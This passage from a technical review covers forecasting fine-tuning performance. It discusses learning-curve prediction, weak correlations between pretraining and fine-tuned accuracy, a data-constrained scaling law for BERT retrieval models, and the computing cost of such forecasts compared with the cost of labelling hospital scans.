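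After seeing the first 20% of a run, the network forecast the remaining accuracies with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic law, even though the logistic law used the true future loss. The network's 10–90% range contained 77.6% of the actual results, close to the intended 80%. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish ahead 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

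Like Jain and colleagues' random forest, this method learns the shape of a new curve from many old ones. However, Hu and colleagues tested it on pretraining runs, where the horizontal axis is compute, so their results don't show how well it would forecast fine-tuning on a growing set of labelled examples.

Forecasting across model sizes and training stages is riskier. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures and fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated accuracy before fine-tuning with accuracy after it. The average correlation was about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones.

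For the smaller models, the correlation was −0.31 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and −0.34 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With nine mixtures, a correlation needs an absolute value above about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These values are weak evidence that the order reverses, but they don't support using either benchmark to choose a small model before fine-tuning.

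The same study has a clearer example of a trend that did not hold at a larger model size. Compared with ordinary filtered web text, pretraining on educational web pages raised accuracy on tests like MNLI by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. The reversal was weaker after fine-tuning but still present. A developer who compared the two datasets only on the small model would have picked the wrong one for the larger model on those tests.

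The closest recent match to the hospital's situation is a law for small datasets that a model reads many times. In *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (November 2026), Fu and Zhan study search models that match questions to passages. They fine-tuned five sizes of the language model BERT on seven amounts of data, from 5,000 to 320,000 question–passage pairs. Each run continued until the model began to overfit, and they recorded the lowest loss it reached:

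$$L(N,U) = 100.3\,N^{-0.161}\,U^{-0.206},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary and word positions, and $U$ is the number of different training pairs. Doubling the data lowers the loss by 13%, and doubling the model size lowers it by 11%. This is a product, like the transfer-gap formula, but with model size in place of the amount of pretraining.

Fu and Zhan then fitted the law to the 15 runs with the three smallest models and at most 80,000 pairs, and used it to forecast the other 20. The average error was 3.1% and the largest 7.1%. For the four runs with the largest models and the most data, the average was 4.5%. You can tell from forecasts this accurate that doubling the data is worthwhile, but not which of two plans is better when their expected losses differ by 2%.

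Loss also tracked search quality closely in this study, with a correlation of −0.98 or stronger with four standard measures, whereas Lourie and colleagues found mixed results. But all 35 runs shared one architecture family, one dataset and one training recipe. The fitted law also has no floor, so it predicts that the loss will keep falling towards zero, and the data don't support that prediction far beyond 320,000 pairs.

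### What a forecast costs

| Approach | What has to run | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability score | One forward pass per source model | Under a minute for a ResNet-50 with LogME | An order at the current data size |
| Forecast for one model | Fine-tuning on all the data, a half, a quarter and an eighth, three times each | About 5.6 full fine-tuning runs | One learning curve with a rough range |
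| Accept then Stop | A series of halved samples for every candidate | Less than twice fine-tuning every candidate on the largest sample | A forecast for each candidate |
| Full grid | Many combinations of model size and data size | 35 runs for Fu and Zhan, 20,000 GPU hours for Lin and colleagues | A law that covers sizes nobody has tried |

The 5.6 in the second row assumes that computing time is proportional to the amount of data. Training once at each size then takes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 times as long as one run on all the data, and three repeats take about 5.6 times as long. A full run of ResNet-50 on the aircraft dataset used to test LogME takes roughly 55 minutes, so the forecast would take about five hours. Searching for good settings at every size multiplies this by the number of settings tried.

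When Fu and Zhan trained a medium-sized BERT with five learning rates, the lowest loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.008, although the time taken to reach it varied a lot. This suggests that in a similar case, a user could search for a learning rate once and reuse it, as long as each run continues past its lowest loss. The evidence comes from one model on one task, and weight decay did affect the result.

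For the hospital, computing may cost less than labelling. If a radiologist needs five minutes per scan, labelling 2,000 more scans would take about 167 hours.
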